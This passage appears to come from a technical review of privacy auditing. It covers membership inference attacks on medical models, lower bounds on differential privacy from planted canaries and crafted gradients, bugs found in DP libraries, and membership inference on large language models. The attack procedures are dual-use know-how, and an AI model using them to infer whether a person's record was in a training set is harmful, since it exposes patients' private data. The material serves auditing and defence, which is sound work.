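The study's formula for the standard error of each AUC appears to contain misprints. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a record with a true AUC of 0.5 and 0.016 for one with a true AUC of 0.95. If the models leaked nothing, the highest AUC among the 418,007 records in the largest dataset would typically be just under 0.7. Chance can therefore explain many of the moderately high AUCs but none of the near-perfect ones.

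Taking each patient's highest score biases the results upward. Patients in EMBED have 18 or 19 mammograms on average. If none of a patient's 18 mammograms leaked anything and the errors were independent, the highest AUC would typically be 0.57. The real bias is probably smaller, because similar images tested on the same 200 models have similar errors. Knolle and colleagues also publish the record-level scores and each patient's average, which avoid this bias.

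How well the highest AUC among a patient's mammograms reflects the risk of a real attack depends on which images the attacker has. Someone with all of them could combine the evidence and do at least as well as with the most revealing one, so the highest AUC may understate the risk. An insurer with a single mammogram can only achieve the AUC for that image, which may be much lower.

This noise affects how to read one result on differential privacy. Knolle and colleagues trained models on PTB-XL and EMBED with different values of ε, and patients' risk fell as the protection got stronger. At ε = 1, however, some patients had a higher AUC than the guarantee allows. Knolle and colleagues attribute this to the guarantee covering one record while some patients contributed several, and they expect a guarantee for each patient to solve it. That is sound in theory, but noise would also produce such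 cases. For the kind of noise that private training adds, ε = 1 limits the AUC to roughly 0.58 in a dataset the size of PTB-XL. With a standard error of 0.04, about one patient in 50 would score above that limit even if the model leaked nothing. To tell the two explanations apart, the audit would need more models, or a second set of models for the patients who exceeded the limit.

Knolle and colleagues use "near-perfect" for an AUC of at least 0.95, but an attack that meets this threshold can still miss many models. If the two curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, and only 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. An insurer who tolerates one false accusation in 1,000 would miss this patient in nearly four out of five models that had trained on her record. Carlini and colleagues' objection to the AUC therefore still partly applies when the auditor calculates it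 for one person. The AUC is still a practical choice because it uses all 200 models, whereas the 100 "out" models are too few to measure an FPR below 1% directly.

### Larger models and finer images

Knolle and colleagues repeated the audit with larger models on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin images:

| Model | Images with an AUC of 0.95 or more | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|
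| Small convolutional network | None | 0 |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Same vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 | 1,600 |

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two common designs for image classifiers. The difference between the first two rows is too small to be meaningful, but the overall increase is far too large to be due to chance. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly, which fits Feldman's argument that accurate models have to memorise rare cases.

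Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the last and by far the largest step occurred when the same architecture was given higher-resolution images. Finer detail probably makes individual images easier to memorise, so a hospital that keeps its model small but doubles the resolution may also expose more patients. All the models used training settings tuned beforehand, so some of the larger ones may have leaked more than they would have with settings tuned for them.

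Fitzpatrick 17k doesn't identify patients, so the audit treats each image as a different person. If several images show the same patient, their scores are probably too low. Knolle and colleagues avoided this problem elsewhere by sampling patients instead of records.

On CheXpert, the number of highly vulnerable patients also rose with model size, though the attacks were generally less successful. The vision transformers diagnosed patients less well than the convolutional networks did, so a hospital that chose one would have put its patients' privacy at greater risk and got a worse model. Leaks therefore don't always result from a trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

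### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset with the dataset as a whole to see who was most at risk. In the emergency department data, this 1% contained 31% more records of Black patients than expected, 18% more of cancer patients, and 126% more of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

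The difference was largest for the mammograms. Those with a finding suspicious of cancer appeared among the most exposed records almost 13 times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density and had no labels for tumours. Mammograms of extremely dense breasts, which are uncommon, appeared more than eight times as often as expected. An attacker who tries to identify members of this dataset would therefore succeed disproportionately often with women whose mammograms show something they may want to keep from an insurer.

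The strongly over-represented groups were mostly small, with less than 20% of a dataset's records. Group size correlated only weakly to moderately with over-representation, so it is at most part of the explanation. Knolle and colleagues note that race and breast density are probably entangled in the mammogram data.

Two features of the method limit what can be concluded from these figures about individuals. The most exposed 1% contains the same number of records however much the model leaks, so a group can be heavily over-represented in it while its members' absolute risk is small. The statistical tests also count records rather than patients. One patient with 20 similar mammograms can account for 20 entries in the top 1%, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

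### Attacks with less than the full record

The patient-level scores assume that the adversary has the complete record. For two datasets, Knolle and colleagues also tested adversaries who have only part of it, by setting the missing values to zero before querying the model. In the emergency department data, they kept 20 of the 64 features, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival. In PTB-XL, they kept one of the 12 channels of the electrocardiogram. The attacks generally became less successful, but some patients still had a high AUC. An acquaintance who knows roughly why one of these patients went to hospital and what the nurse measured may know enough to carry out the attack.

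Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA, which compares the model's confidence in the target record with its confidence in other records. They simulated an attacker who couldn't access the training data or train any models. Their only reference model was a third model from the same library, trained on a different collection of X-rays called PadChest, and the attack didn't need a graphics processor.

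The most realistic attack in the study predicted which of 50,000 X-rays, 25,000 from each dataset, the model had trained on. Its AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model, both clearly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The figures are hard to interpret, though, because members and non-members came from different hospitals. Knolle and colleagues warn that this makes them incomparable with the standard test, where both come from the same source, but argue that real attackers would face the same difference. A model may well be more confident about any X-ray from the hospital that supplied its training data, including X-rays it never trained on. The CheXpert pictures were members in one attack and non-members in the other, so easier pictures at one hospital can't alone explain the result. But only a test on CheXpert pictures that the developers had left out of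 training could separate recognizing a patient from recognizing a hospital. The AUCs are also pooled, so they don't show whether the attack would have worked for any particular patient.

### Any dataset, or this one

Each of the 200 models in the medical audit was trained on a different random half of the same patients. Jälkö and colleagues object that this overstates the risk. Two random halves share about half their patients, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on completely new patients would. Their logits vary less, so the "in" and "out" curves are narrower and the AUC is higher.

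If each model trains on $N$ of the $N_+$ records in the pool, the variance shrinks by a factor of about $f = 1 - N/N_+$, and the AUC estimate becomes

$$\widehat{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{f}} \cdot \frac{\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{in}$ and $\sigma_{out}$ are the standard deviations for fresh datasets. With random halves, $f$ is 0.5. A true AUC of 0.80 then appears as 0.88, and a reported 0.95 corresponds to a true value of 0.88. This is the largest possible correction, because some of the variation comes from the random starting weights, and drawing from a fixed pool doesn't reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues estimate the two parts separately by training on different shares of the pool. Knolle and colleagues' near-perfect scores may thus be somewhat too high, but the correction doesn't bring them anywhere near 0.5.

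Guépin and colleagues have the opposite complaint. They think an audit of a model that is about to be released shouldn't vary the dataset at all. They called a record high-risk if its AUC in their specific setup, where the dataset stays fixed, was above 0.8, and counted how many of these the average setup, with its randomly drawn datasets, put at 0.8 or below:

| Data and target model | Records in the dataset | High-risk records missed | Typical error in the AUC |
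|---|---|---|---|
| US census, Synthpop | 1,000 | 94% | 0.07 |
| US census, BayNet | 1,000 | 73% | 0.05 |
| UK census, Synthpop | 1,000 | 94% | 0.14 |
| UK census, BayNet | 1,000 | 67% | 0.04 |
| US census, classifier | 2,000 | 100% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier | 10,000 | 40% | 0.07 |

The paper's headline figure of 94% is for Synthpop, a synthetic data generator. The figure for the classifiers ranges from 40% to 100%. In a later version of the study, Krčo, Guépin and colleagues (2025) add that the two setups tend to differ more for smaller datasets. This makes sense, since a few similar people matter more among 1,000 records than among 100,000.

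The miss rates make the errors in AUC look larger than they are. For Synthpop on the US census, the AUCs from the two setups differed by more than 0.1 for only 15% of records, and by 0.26 at most. A record with an AUC of 0.81 in one setup and 0.79 in the other counts as missed. Guépin and colleagues take a miss rate near zero as the benchmark for a good approximation, but noise alone would push some records across the 0.8 threshold. For the census generators, they used 1,000 models per setup, which brought the standard deviation of each AUC down to about 0.01, so noise can't explain a miss rate of 94%. For CIFAR-10 they used 256, and the standard error near an AUC of 0.8 is almost 0.03, so part of the 40% miss rate is probably due to chance.

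The two setups disagree about individual records, but their mean AUCs over 500 census records were nearly identical, at 0.601 in the specific setup and 0.600 in the average one. The average setup misjudges individuals' risk, as one would expect if it averages each person's risk over many possible datasets.

Both setups are valid, since an auditor can use random datasets to test a training method or a fixed dataset to test the data that a hospital actually has. Jälkö and colleagues' correction is appropriate for testing the method, since future datasets will contain new patients. The medical audit falls between the two, because its models trained on random halves of the data that a hospital would normally use in full. More data usually reduces each patient's influence, as it does in published averages.

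Even with a fixed dataset, training is random, so an average over training runs doesn't quite describe the released model. If Vera's AUC is 0.8, some runs produce models that reveal her membership and others don't, and the attacker will see only one of these models. The hospital can check whether its model reveals her membership by running the attack on it before release and looking at Vera's score.

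### Defences and their most exposed records

Developers also use pooled results to choose between defences, which can lead them to pick the wrong one. A defence might make ordinary records almost undetectable but leave outliers as exposed as before. Its pooled results would still look excellent, because nearly all records are ordinary.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five empirical defences, which are training methods that aim to resist attacks but have no mathematical guarantee. They used stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, and measured success on the most vulnerable records. The original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten, and the ranking of the defences changed. These results are a strong argument against choosing a defence by its pooled score. None of the five could compete with differentially private training tuned for high accuracy, even though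 that training used too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. This suggests that a little noise in training can protect outliers in practice even without such a guarantee.

To observe a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ for a fixed record, an auditor needs on the order of $1/\alpha$ models that didn't train on it. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack produces one false positive on average across 1,000 such models, and a reliable estimate takes several thousand. Aerni and colleagues therefore needed 20,000 models to measure individual CIFAR-10 pictures, and few developers could repeat this for every defence they consider. Aerni and colleagues also propose a method that needs less compute, in which the auditor inserts a few hundred canaries that resemble the most vulnerable records and pools the attack's results over the canaries alone. The result is still an average, but it includes only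 records meant to be worst cases, so ordinary records no longer obscure the risk to vulnerable ones.

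## Planted records and lower bounds on differential privacy

Aerni and colleagues found that differentially private training outperformed all five defences they tested, even though its formal guarantee was too weak to ensure any protection. Such a guarantee is an upper bound on leakage, and the true leakage may be far lower. Developers have reason to hope it is, because strong guarantees reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best private CIFAR-10 models were 60% accurate at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%, whereas ordinary training exceeds 99%. If training with a claimed ε of 8 leaked no more than ε = 1 allows, a hospital could have a fairly accurate model and strong protection. An auditor can find a lower bound on the leakage by planting a canary, measuring how reliably an attack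 detects it, and calculating the smallest ε that would allow such an attack.

### From attack rates to a lower bound

Take a fixed dataset and a canary, and train the model many times with the canary and many times without it. For a given attack, let $Y$ be the set of models for which it answers "member". A model trained with the canary lands in $Y$ with probability TPR, and a model trained without it lands there with probability FPR. Putting these two probabilities into the definition of differential privacy gives

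$$TPR \le e^{\varepsilon}\,FPR + \delta.$$

This inequality and its counterpart for "non-member" answers are the two from which Humphries and colleagues derived their limit on the adversary's advantage. Solving both for ε yields a lower bound:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{TPR - \delta}{FPR},\; \ln\frac{1 - FPR - \delta}{1 - TPR}\right\}.$$

An attack with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 5% implies that ε is at least $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. If the developers claimed ε = 1, their claim is false. The second term gives a useful bound for an attack that only recognises non-members, as the low-loss attack on CIFAR-10 did.

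The auditor only has estimates of these rates. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it. The estimated FPR is zero, which would make ε infinite. But an attack with a true FPR of 0.1% would also make no false accusations in 1,000 models more than a third of the time. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson limits, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion. The 95% upper limit $p$ on the FPR solves $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$, so $p$ is about 0.3%. By the same calculation, the TPR is at least 99.7%, and the certified bound is

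$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.997}{0.003} \approx 5.8.$$

Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%. No attack can certify a higher ε than this from these 2,000 models, however much they leak. Certifying ε = 8 with a flawless attack would take almost 9,000 models of each kind, and ε = 10 would take about 66,000.

Sampling error also lowers the bound from an imperfect attack. Record A from the earlier example, with a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%, would give a bound of $\ln 37 \approx 3.6$ if the auditor knew the rates exactly. With 1,000 models of each kind, the auditor can certify only about 3.0.

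Many recent audits get past this cap by assuming that the attack's scores follow two normal curves of equal width. The auditor uses the measured rates to estimate the distance between the curves, then calculates ε from their far tails, where there are no observations. Under this assumption, the flawless attack above would give a lower bound on ε of about 38 at δ = 0.00001 instead of 5.8. Modi and colleagues identify this as one of two shortcuts behind the audits that came closest to the claimed ε. The other is to try many score thresholds and report the best result without correcting for the search. Both can inflate the measured ε.

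### Poisoned records and crafted gradients

Nearly all these audits test DP-SGD, the usual method of differentially private training. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient, the change the record would make to the parameters. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length $C$ to that length (clipping), adds the gradients up and adds normally distributed noise in proportion to $C$. The claimed ε is calculated by adding up the leakage over all steps, assuming the adversary sees the model after each one.

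Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested DP-SGD with poisoned records, which they designed to shift the model in a way that an attack could recognise. A standard kind of poison, a picture with a small white square in the corner and a wrong label, gave a bound of at most 0.11 on pictures of clothes, even when they added no noise at all. Such records rely on very large gradients, which clipping cuts down. They therefore designed a new canary:

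1. Find the direction in which the training data vary least, and place the canary there, at about the same distance from zero as ordinary records.
2. Give it the label that a trained model considers least likely.
3. Insert one, two, four or eight copies. Because several copies leak more than one, divide the resulting bound by the number of copies.
4. Train 500 models with the canary and 500 without it to choose a score threshold, then train another 500 of each to measure the two rates.

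Few ordinary records push the model in the canary's direction, so the canary's effect is detectable even after its gradient is clipped. The attack only needs to query the trained model. For a small network trained on shopping records with a claimed ε of 4, the new canary gave a measured ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured ε against a series of increasingly powerful adversaries in the differential privacy game. The weakest can only query the finished model. Stronger ones plant poisoned records or see the model after every training step. The strongest inserts gradients of its own design and also chooses the rest of the dataset. The measured ε matched the claimed ε for the strongest adversary and was far lower for realistic ones.

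A crafted gradient works so well because it can have the full length $C$ at every step and point in a direction that no real record's gradient takes, which is exactly the case that the theory protects against. The auditor only has to check whether each noisy update has moved in that direction.

That left open whether the claimed ε was accurate only for artificial datasets. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) obtained tight estimates on natural datasets, provided that the adversary sees every update. The method needed two training runs instead of thousands, because each step of a run provides a measurement of leakage, and composition theorems, which describe how leakage accumulates, convert the leakage per step into an ε for the whole run.

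Neither study helps much with Vera's insurer, who sees only the outputs of a finished model. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) did not use the updates, but they chose the parameters from which training starts. The claimed ε holds for any starting point, so the auditor may pick the worst one. A good choice is a model that already fits ordinary records, because their gradients are then small and the canary's gradient stands out. With a claimed ε of 10, they measured values of up to 7.21.

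Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) audited the case in which the adversary sees only the final model, including its parameters, but can still insert crafted gradients. According to Modi and colleagues, the auditor trains a separate model to find the parameter that changes most during training, aims the canary's gradients at that parameter alone, and measures how far it moves. Modi and colleagues class this audit as nearly tight, a category in which the measured ε can come within about 30% of the claimed ε.

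Modi and colleagues also ran their own audits, with 200 models of each kind, planted records and a score based on the final model's loss. The audits that need nothing beyond queries to the final model compare as follows:

| Audit | Data | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Shopping records | 4 | 0.46 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Handwritten digits, 1,000 records | 10 | 7.21 |
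| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10, 1,000 records | 10 | 6.95 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Handwritten digits, full dataset | 10 | 6.48 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10, full dataset | 10 | 4.96 |
| Modi and colleagues, low-variance canary | Handwritten digits | 10 | 3.46 |
| Modi and colleagues, low-variance canary | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.93 |
| Modi and colleagues, mislabelled picture | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.47 |

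### Why query-only audits measure less

The gap arises either because the attacks and canaries are still too weak to find leakage that exists, or because hiding the training steps protects people in a way the theory doesn't account for.

Weak audits explain a good part of the gap between measured and claimed ε. Between 2020 and 2024, the best measured ε rose from about a tenth of the claimed value to about seven tenths, although DP-SGD did not change. In the last two rows of the table, the claimed ε and the dataset are the same, but the better canary gives a measured value six times as high. A developer who had only tried mislabelled pictures might have concluded that the training was practically private.

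Random starting parameters also appear to give real protection. Jagielski and colleagues varied the amount of randomness in the starting parameters of small networks trained to tell T-shirts from trousers. At a claimed ε of 16, the measured value was 2.43 when every run began from the same parameters, 0.72 with the usual amount of randomness and 0.16 with twice that. The models were 96–98% accurate on their training data throughout. Random starting parameters make the finished models differ for reasons unrelated to the canary, so its effect is harder to detect. The claimed ε does not reflect this because it has to hold for every starting point.

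A hospital can count on this protection only if it starts training from random parameters. If it fine-tunes a public model, outsiders know the starting parameters. That model probably already fits ordinary records well, which brings the hospital closer to the worst case that Annamalai and De Cristofaro constructed.

Hiding the intermediate models is a less certain defence. Theorists have shown that it can strengthen privacy considerably in some settings, but the audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot came close to the claimed ε with access only to the final model. Their canary required crafted gradients, however, which a hospital can rule out by computing its own gradients. An outsider can only supply a record, whose gradients depend on the model and change in length and direction during training.

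Modi and colleagues tried to find input records that would reproduce a crafted-gradient attack, but failed because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training. This is some evidence that restricting attackers to input records protects people, but not proof, because a better search might succeed.

Their main experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They added a filter to DP-SGD that discards the records with the largest gradients in each class after every pass through the data, removing 8–10% of the images in total. They proved that this leaves the claimed ε unchanged. With the filter, the measured ε for the low-variance canary fell from 3.46 to 0 on the digits and from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy usually fell by no more than about one percentage point. They also designed a canary to evade the filter, but the filter always discarded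 it before training ended. Even with the filter off, this canary leaked less than the image they had started from.

Crafted gradients could defeat the filter. An attacker who knew its settings inserted two groups of gradients that largely cancelled out, and the filter removed one group and exposed the other. The measured ε for the whole group of canaries was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. This doesn't contradict the claimed ε of 10, which covers only one record, but it shows that a change that brings the measured ε down to zero in one set of audits can increase leakage in another. Modi and colleagues accept that their result could mean either that the filtered training is more private than the theory can show or that auditors need better tests.

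Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing with cryptanalysis, the attempt to break ciphers, which helps people design ciphers but doesn't prove any of them secure. If an audit measures an ε of 0.5 for a model with a claimed ε of 10, it shows that certain attacks failed to reveal more leakage, so a hospital can't promise its patients an ε of 0.5.

### Many canaries in one training run

Training thousands of models is out of the question for a large network. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to get a valid bound from a single training run. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, set out the procedure:

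1. Prepare a large number of canaries, often several thousand, and choose at random which half to include.
2. Train one model on the ordinary data and the included canaries.
3. Score every canary, for example by its loss.
4. Guess that the canaries with the best scores were included and those with the worst were not. Abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

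The last step uses the same limit on the adversary's advantage, which at δ = 0 means that a guess about a fair coin is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proved that the count of correct guesses remains valid when the canaries share one model. If 70 of 100 guesses are right, the 95% lower confidence limit on the success probability is about 61.5%, so ε is at least $\ln(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$. If all 100 are right, the lower bound on ε is 3.5. If 1,000 out of 1,000 are right, it is 5.8, the same bound as a flawless attack on the 2,000 models above gives.

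Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, compared the computing time of two audits on CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy. The audit with one canary and 1,288 training runs took 170 hours on a GPU, including the time to design the canary, and its attack had a TPR of 72% at a 5% FPR. The audit with 1,000 canaries and one training run took 1.3 hours, and its attack had a TPR of 31% at the same FPR.

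The 72% is the record-level risk of one canary, whereas the 31% is pooled over 1,000 canaries in one model. A one-run audit therefore gives a valid bound on ε but little information about any single record.

Single-run audits also lose power because they don't use reference models, which would take too much computation to train. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this with quantile regression, the method Thaker and colleagues used for unseen classes, which needs only one small extra network. In query-only audits of CIFAR-10 models, this raised the average measured ε from 0.21 to 0.25. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and both figures are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses for every run and reported the highest bound, as earlier studies had done.

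### Canaries that interfere with each other

Similar canaries also make one another harder to detect, as similar images did in the onion effect, because a model trained on one has already learned part of what it would learn from another.

Dagréou and colleagues address this with a method called IBIS, which looks for canaries that have a strong effect on their own scores and little effect on each other's:

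1. Estimate how much removing each training picture would change the model's loss on that picture and on other candidates.
2. Build the set one picture at a time, always adding the picture whose effect on its own loss is largest compared with the effect of any canary already chosen.
3. Adjust the pixels to make each canary easier to detect, with a penalty for pairs that look alike to the network's inner layers.

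The penalty reduced the measured interference by about a factor of ten and raised the TPR at a 5% FPR from 11% to 31%. Mislabelled pictures gave a TPR of 22%, and randomly chosen pictures with correct labels gave 5%, the same as guessing.

The improvement mostly disappears in the case that matters for differential privacy. On CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, the measured ε was:

| Claimed ε | IBIS canaries | Mislabelled pictures | Random pictures |
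|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

These are averages over 15 runs, and individual runs vary by up to about 0.4. At a claimed ε of 4 or less, the carefully designed canaries are no better than random pictures.

Other work has kept the canaries and improved the statistics. Counting correct guesses discards information, because a canary with an extreme score counts the same as one just above the threshold. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves, for an auditor who sees every update and inserts crafted gradients. At each step they measure how far the noisy update points in the canary's direction. They then add these measurements up over all $T$ steps and divide by $\sqrt{T}$. If the noise has standard deviation σ in that direction and each step includes the canary with probability $q$,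 the total score has

$$\text{mean } 0,\ \text{variance } \sigma^2 \ \text{ without the canary}, \qquad \text{mean } \sqrt{T}\,qC,\ \text{variance } \sigma^2 + q(1-q)C^2 \ \text{ with it.}$$

Both distributions are normal or nearly normal because each score is a sum of thousands of noisy terms. With 2,500 steps, $q = 0.082$, $C = 1$ and σ = 2.62, their means are 0 and 4.1, about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates both distributions from the canaries' scores, allows for sampling error and calculates the smallest ε that would allow distributions this far apart.

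At a claimed ε of 8, this method gave a measured ε of 6.65 from one run with 5,000 canaries. The original counting method gave 3.33, and a refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gave 4.70. Assuming normal curves is less risky here than in the query-only audits, because the curves follow from how DP-SGD adds noise. An auditor who can only query the model can't use this method, because they have no sequence of noisy updates to add up.

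### Finding mistakes in the code

A claimed ε assumes that the programmers implemented the algorithm correctly. An audit can expose a mistake, but only if the measured ε exceeds the claimed one, so a loose audit misses mistakes that a tight one catches. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by deliberately introducing three errors into training with a claimed ε of 8:

| Error | True ε | Original counting method | Refined counting method | Normal curves |
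|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the clipping length actually used | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Batches twice as large as the accounting assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The normal curves give values above 8 in every row, the refined counting method does so in two, and the original method in none. A query-only audit that measures 1 when the claimed ε is 10 would probably have missed all three. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also used their audit to find bugs that earlier audits had missed, and they encourage developers to include such audits in routine tests.

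Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look for mistakes in the code itself. They run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. Then they run it on a dataset that differs in one record, but make each noisy step return its recorded output. In a correct program, the second run can differ from the first only in what goes into the noisy steps. Any other difference means private data have leaked into a part of the program that the accounting treats as public. If the inputs to a noisy step differ by more than the programmers declared, the program adds too little noise.

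They checked 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. For example:

- Diffprivlib, in linear regression, worked out the noise for certain terms from the lower limit of a feature's range and ignored the upper limit. For a feature that starts at 0, the noise could come out as zero.
- MOSTLY AI, a generator of synthetic data, could spend the same privacy budget twice on one column and report it once, so that the true ε for that step was double the reported one.
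- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, derived its settings from the exact number of training records. Under the definition of differential privacy that the library uses, this number is itself private.

The Opacus problem matters mainly for small datasets, where one more patient changes the number noticeably. A fault in SmartNoise SQL had the opposite effect and made the reported guarantee weaker than it needed to be, which reduces accuracy but does not expose anyone.

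These tests need the source code, so only the developers or others with the same access can run them. They also stop at the first error in each implementation and cover only the datasets the tester tries. Cebere and colleagues state that a test that finds nothing doesn't prove the code correct.

### What a canary has in common with a patient

DP-SGD clips the gradients of a canary and of Vera's blood test to the same maximum length and adds the same amount of noise. The guarantee must hold for every possible record, so if a canary leaks more than the claimed ε allows, the hospital's promise to Vera is false, even if her own record leaks nothing.

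A canary's measured ε does not show how much risk Vera faces. When Dagréou and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models without differential privacy, data augmentation or parameter averaging, the attack found every mislabelled canary but only 6% of random pictures, both at a 5% false positive rate. If Vera is a typical patient, the result for random pictures is the better guide to her risk, and an audit with good canaries would greatly overstate it.

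Some patients' records resemble canaries. If a clerk wrongly records that a patient responded to treatment, the record is like a mislabelled canary. Other records resemble the low-variance canary of Jagielski and colleagues. In blood tests, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) almost always rise and fall together, so a record with one high and the other low lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Such records are rare, and many come from a faulty sample, but a hospital with enough patients will have some. For these patients, the canary's result may be close to their actual risk.

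Unlike a single canary, a patient may also have many records in the training set. A woman with 18 similar mammograms is more like 18 copies of a canary than like one. An ε of 1 for each record then allows an ε of up to 18 for her, so an audit that plants one image tests a weaker guarantee than the one she probably thinks she has.

Defences that remove canaries also affect real patients whose records look like them. The filter that Modi and colleagues tested can't distinguish a planted picture from a genuine rare case, so it drops both. A patient whose record it removes early is better protected, because later training steps no longer use the record. But the model also learns less about similar patients, which, if Feldman is right, makes its predictions for rare cases worse. Modi and colleagues found only mild effects when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records,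 so a hospital with only three patients like Vera can't rely on that result.

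## Targeted audits of large language models

Suppose the hospital also trains a language model on its doctors' letters to draft new ones, and the insurer has obtained a letter about Vera. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training on Vera's letter lowers the loss on that letter, so in principle the insurer can run LiRA as before, using the loss instead of the confidence.

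In practice, the insurer can't afford the reference models. Developers pretrain a large language model on an enormous collection of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of texts for a particular job. Few researchers can pay for even one pretraining run, so most attacks on language models use only the target model's token probabilities. Some compare the loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, because predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Min-K% averages only the lowest token log-probabilities.

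A commercial interface may not return token probabilities, but *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers obtained them anyway.

What counts as a record is also less clear. The insurer might care about one sentence of the letter, the whole letter, or everything the hospital has written about Vera. Standard phrases in her letter will occur in thousands of others, so the model may have trained on most of its sentences without training on the letter itself. Pretraining also usually passes over the text only once, which leaves a fainter trace than an image classifier's many passes over its pictures.

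### Attacks that detected the date

In the first broad test, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran five black-box attacks on pretrained models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Most AUCs were close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. The researchers attributed this to the large training sets, the single training pass over them, and the blurred line between member and non-member texts.

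Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Nearly all of them used models that others had already trained, so they could not randomly choose which texts to train on. Instead, they treated old texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. The two groups therefore differ in date, which a text reveals through the names and events it mentions. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*.

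They exposed the flaw with a "blind" classifier, which never queries the language model:

1. Take the texts that a benchmark labels as members and non-members, and split them in two.
2. Train a simple classifier on the word counts of the first half.
3. Ask it to sort the second half.

On a sound benchmark, a blind classifier, which sees only the text and not the model, would have an AUC of 0.5. On some published benchmarks, it separated members from non-members almost perfectly. On a set of books from Project Gutenberg, it had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the best published attack. On scientific papers split by date, both had an AUC of about 0.75. The attacks may have detected some real traces of training, but their scores on these benchmarks are not evidence that they did.

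Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) call this kind of shortcut "cheating" in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. The problem has continued since the early papers. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a new benchmark in *CheckMIABench* because even subtle differences between members and non-members can invalidate a result.

The targeted game avoids this problem because the letter's date is the same whichever way the coin lands, but somebody has to flip the coin before training. Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, avoid this requirement for random strings, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. Training data often contain these strings, and an auditor can generate many new ones in the same format. Suppose the model has a lower loss on a real key than on all of 999 new ones. If the model had never seen the key, this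 would happen once in 1,000 times, so the auditor knows the false-positive rate for that one record without training a model. If the hospital assigns patient numbers at random, an insurer could test Vera's number in the same way. The method doesn't work for her letter, which isn't a random string, because nobody can generate new versions of it that are fair comparisons.

### Four thousand reference models

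The early failures left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) settled much of this question in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* by training many reference models. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design on C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment they drew a pool of texts, trained each model on a random half of it, and ran LiRA, usually with 128 reference models.

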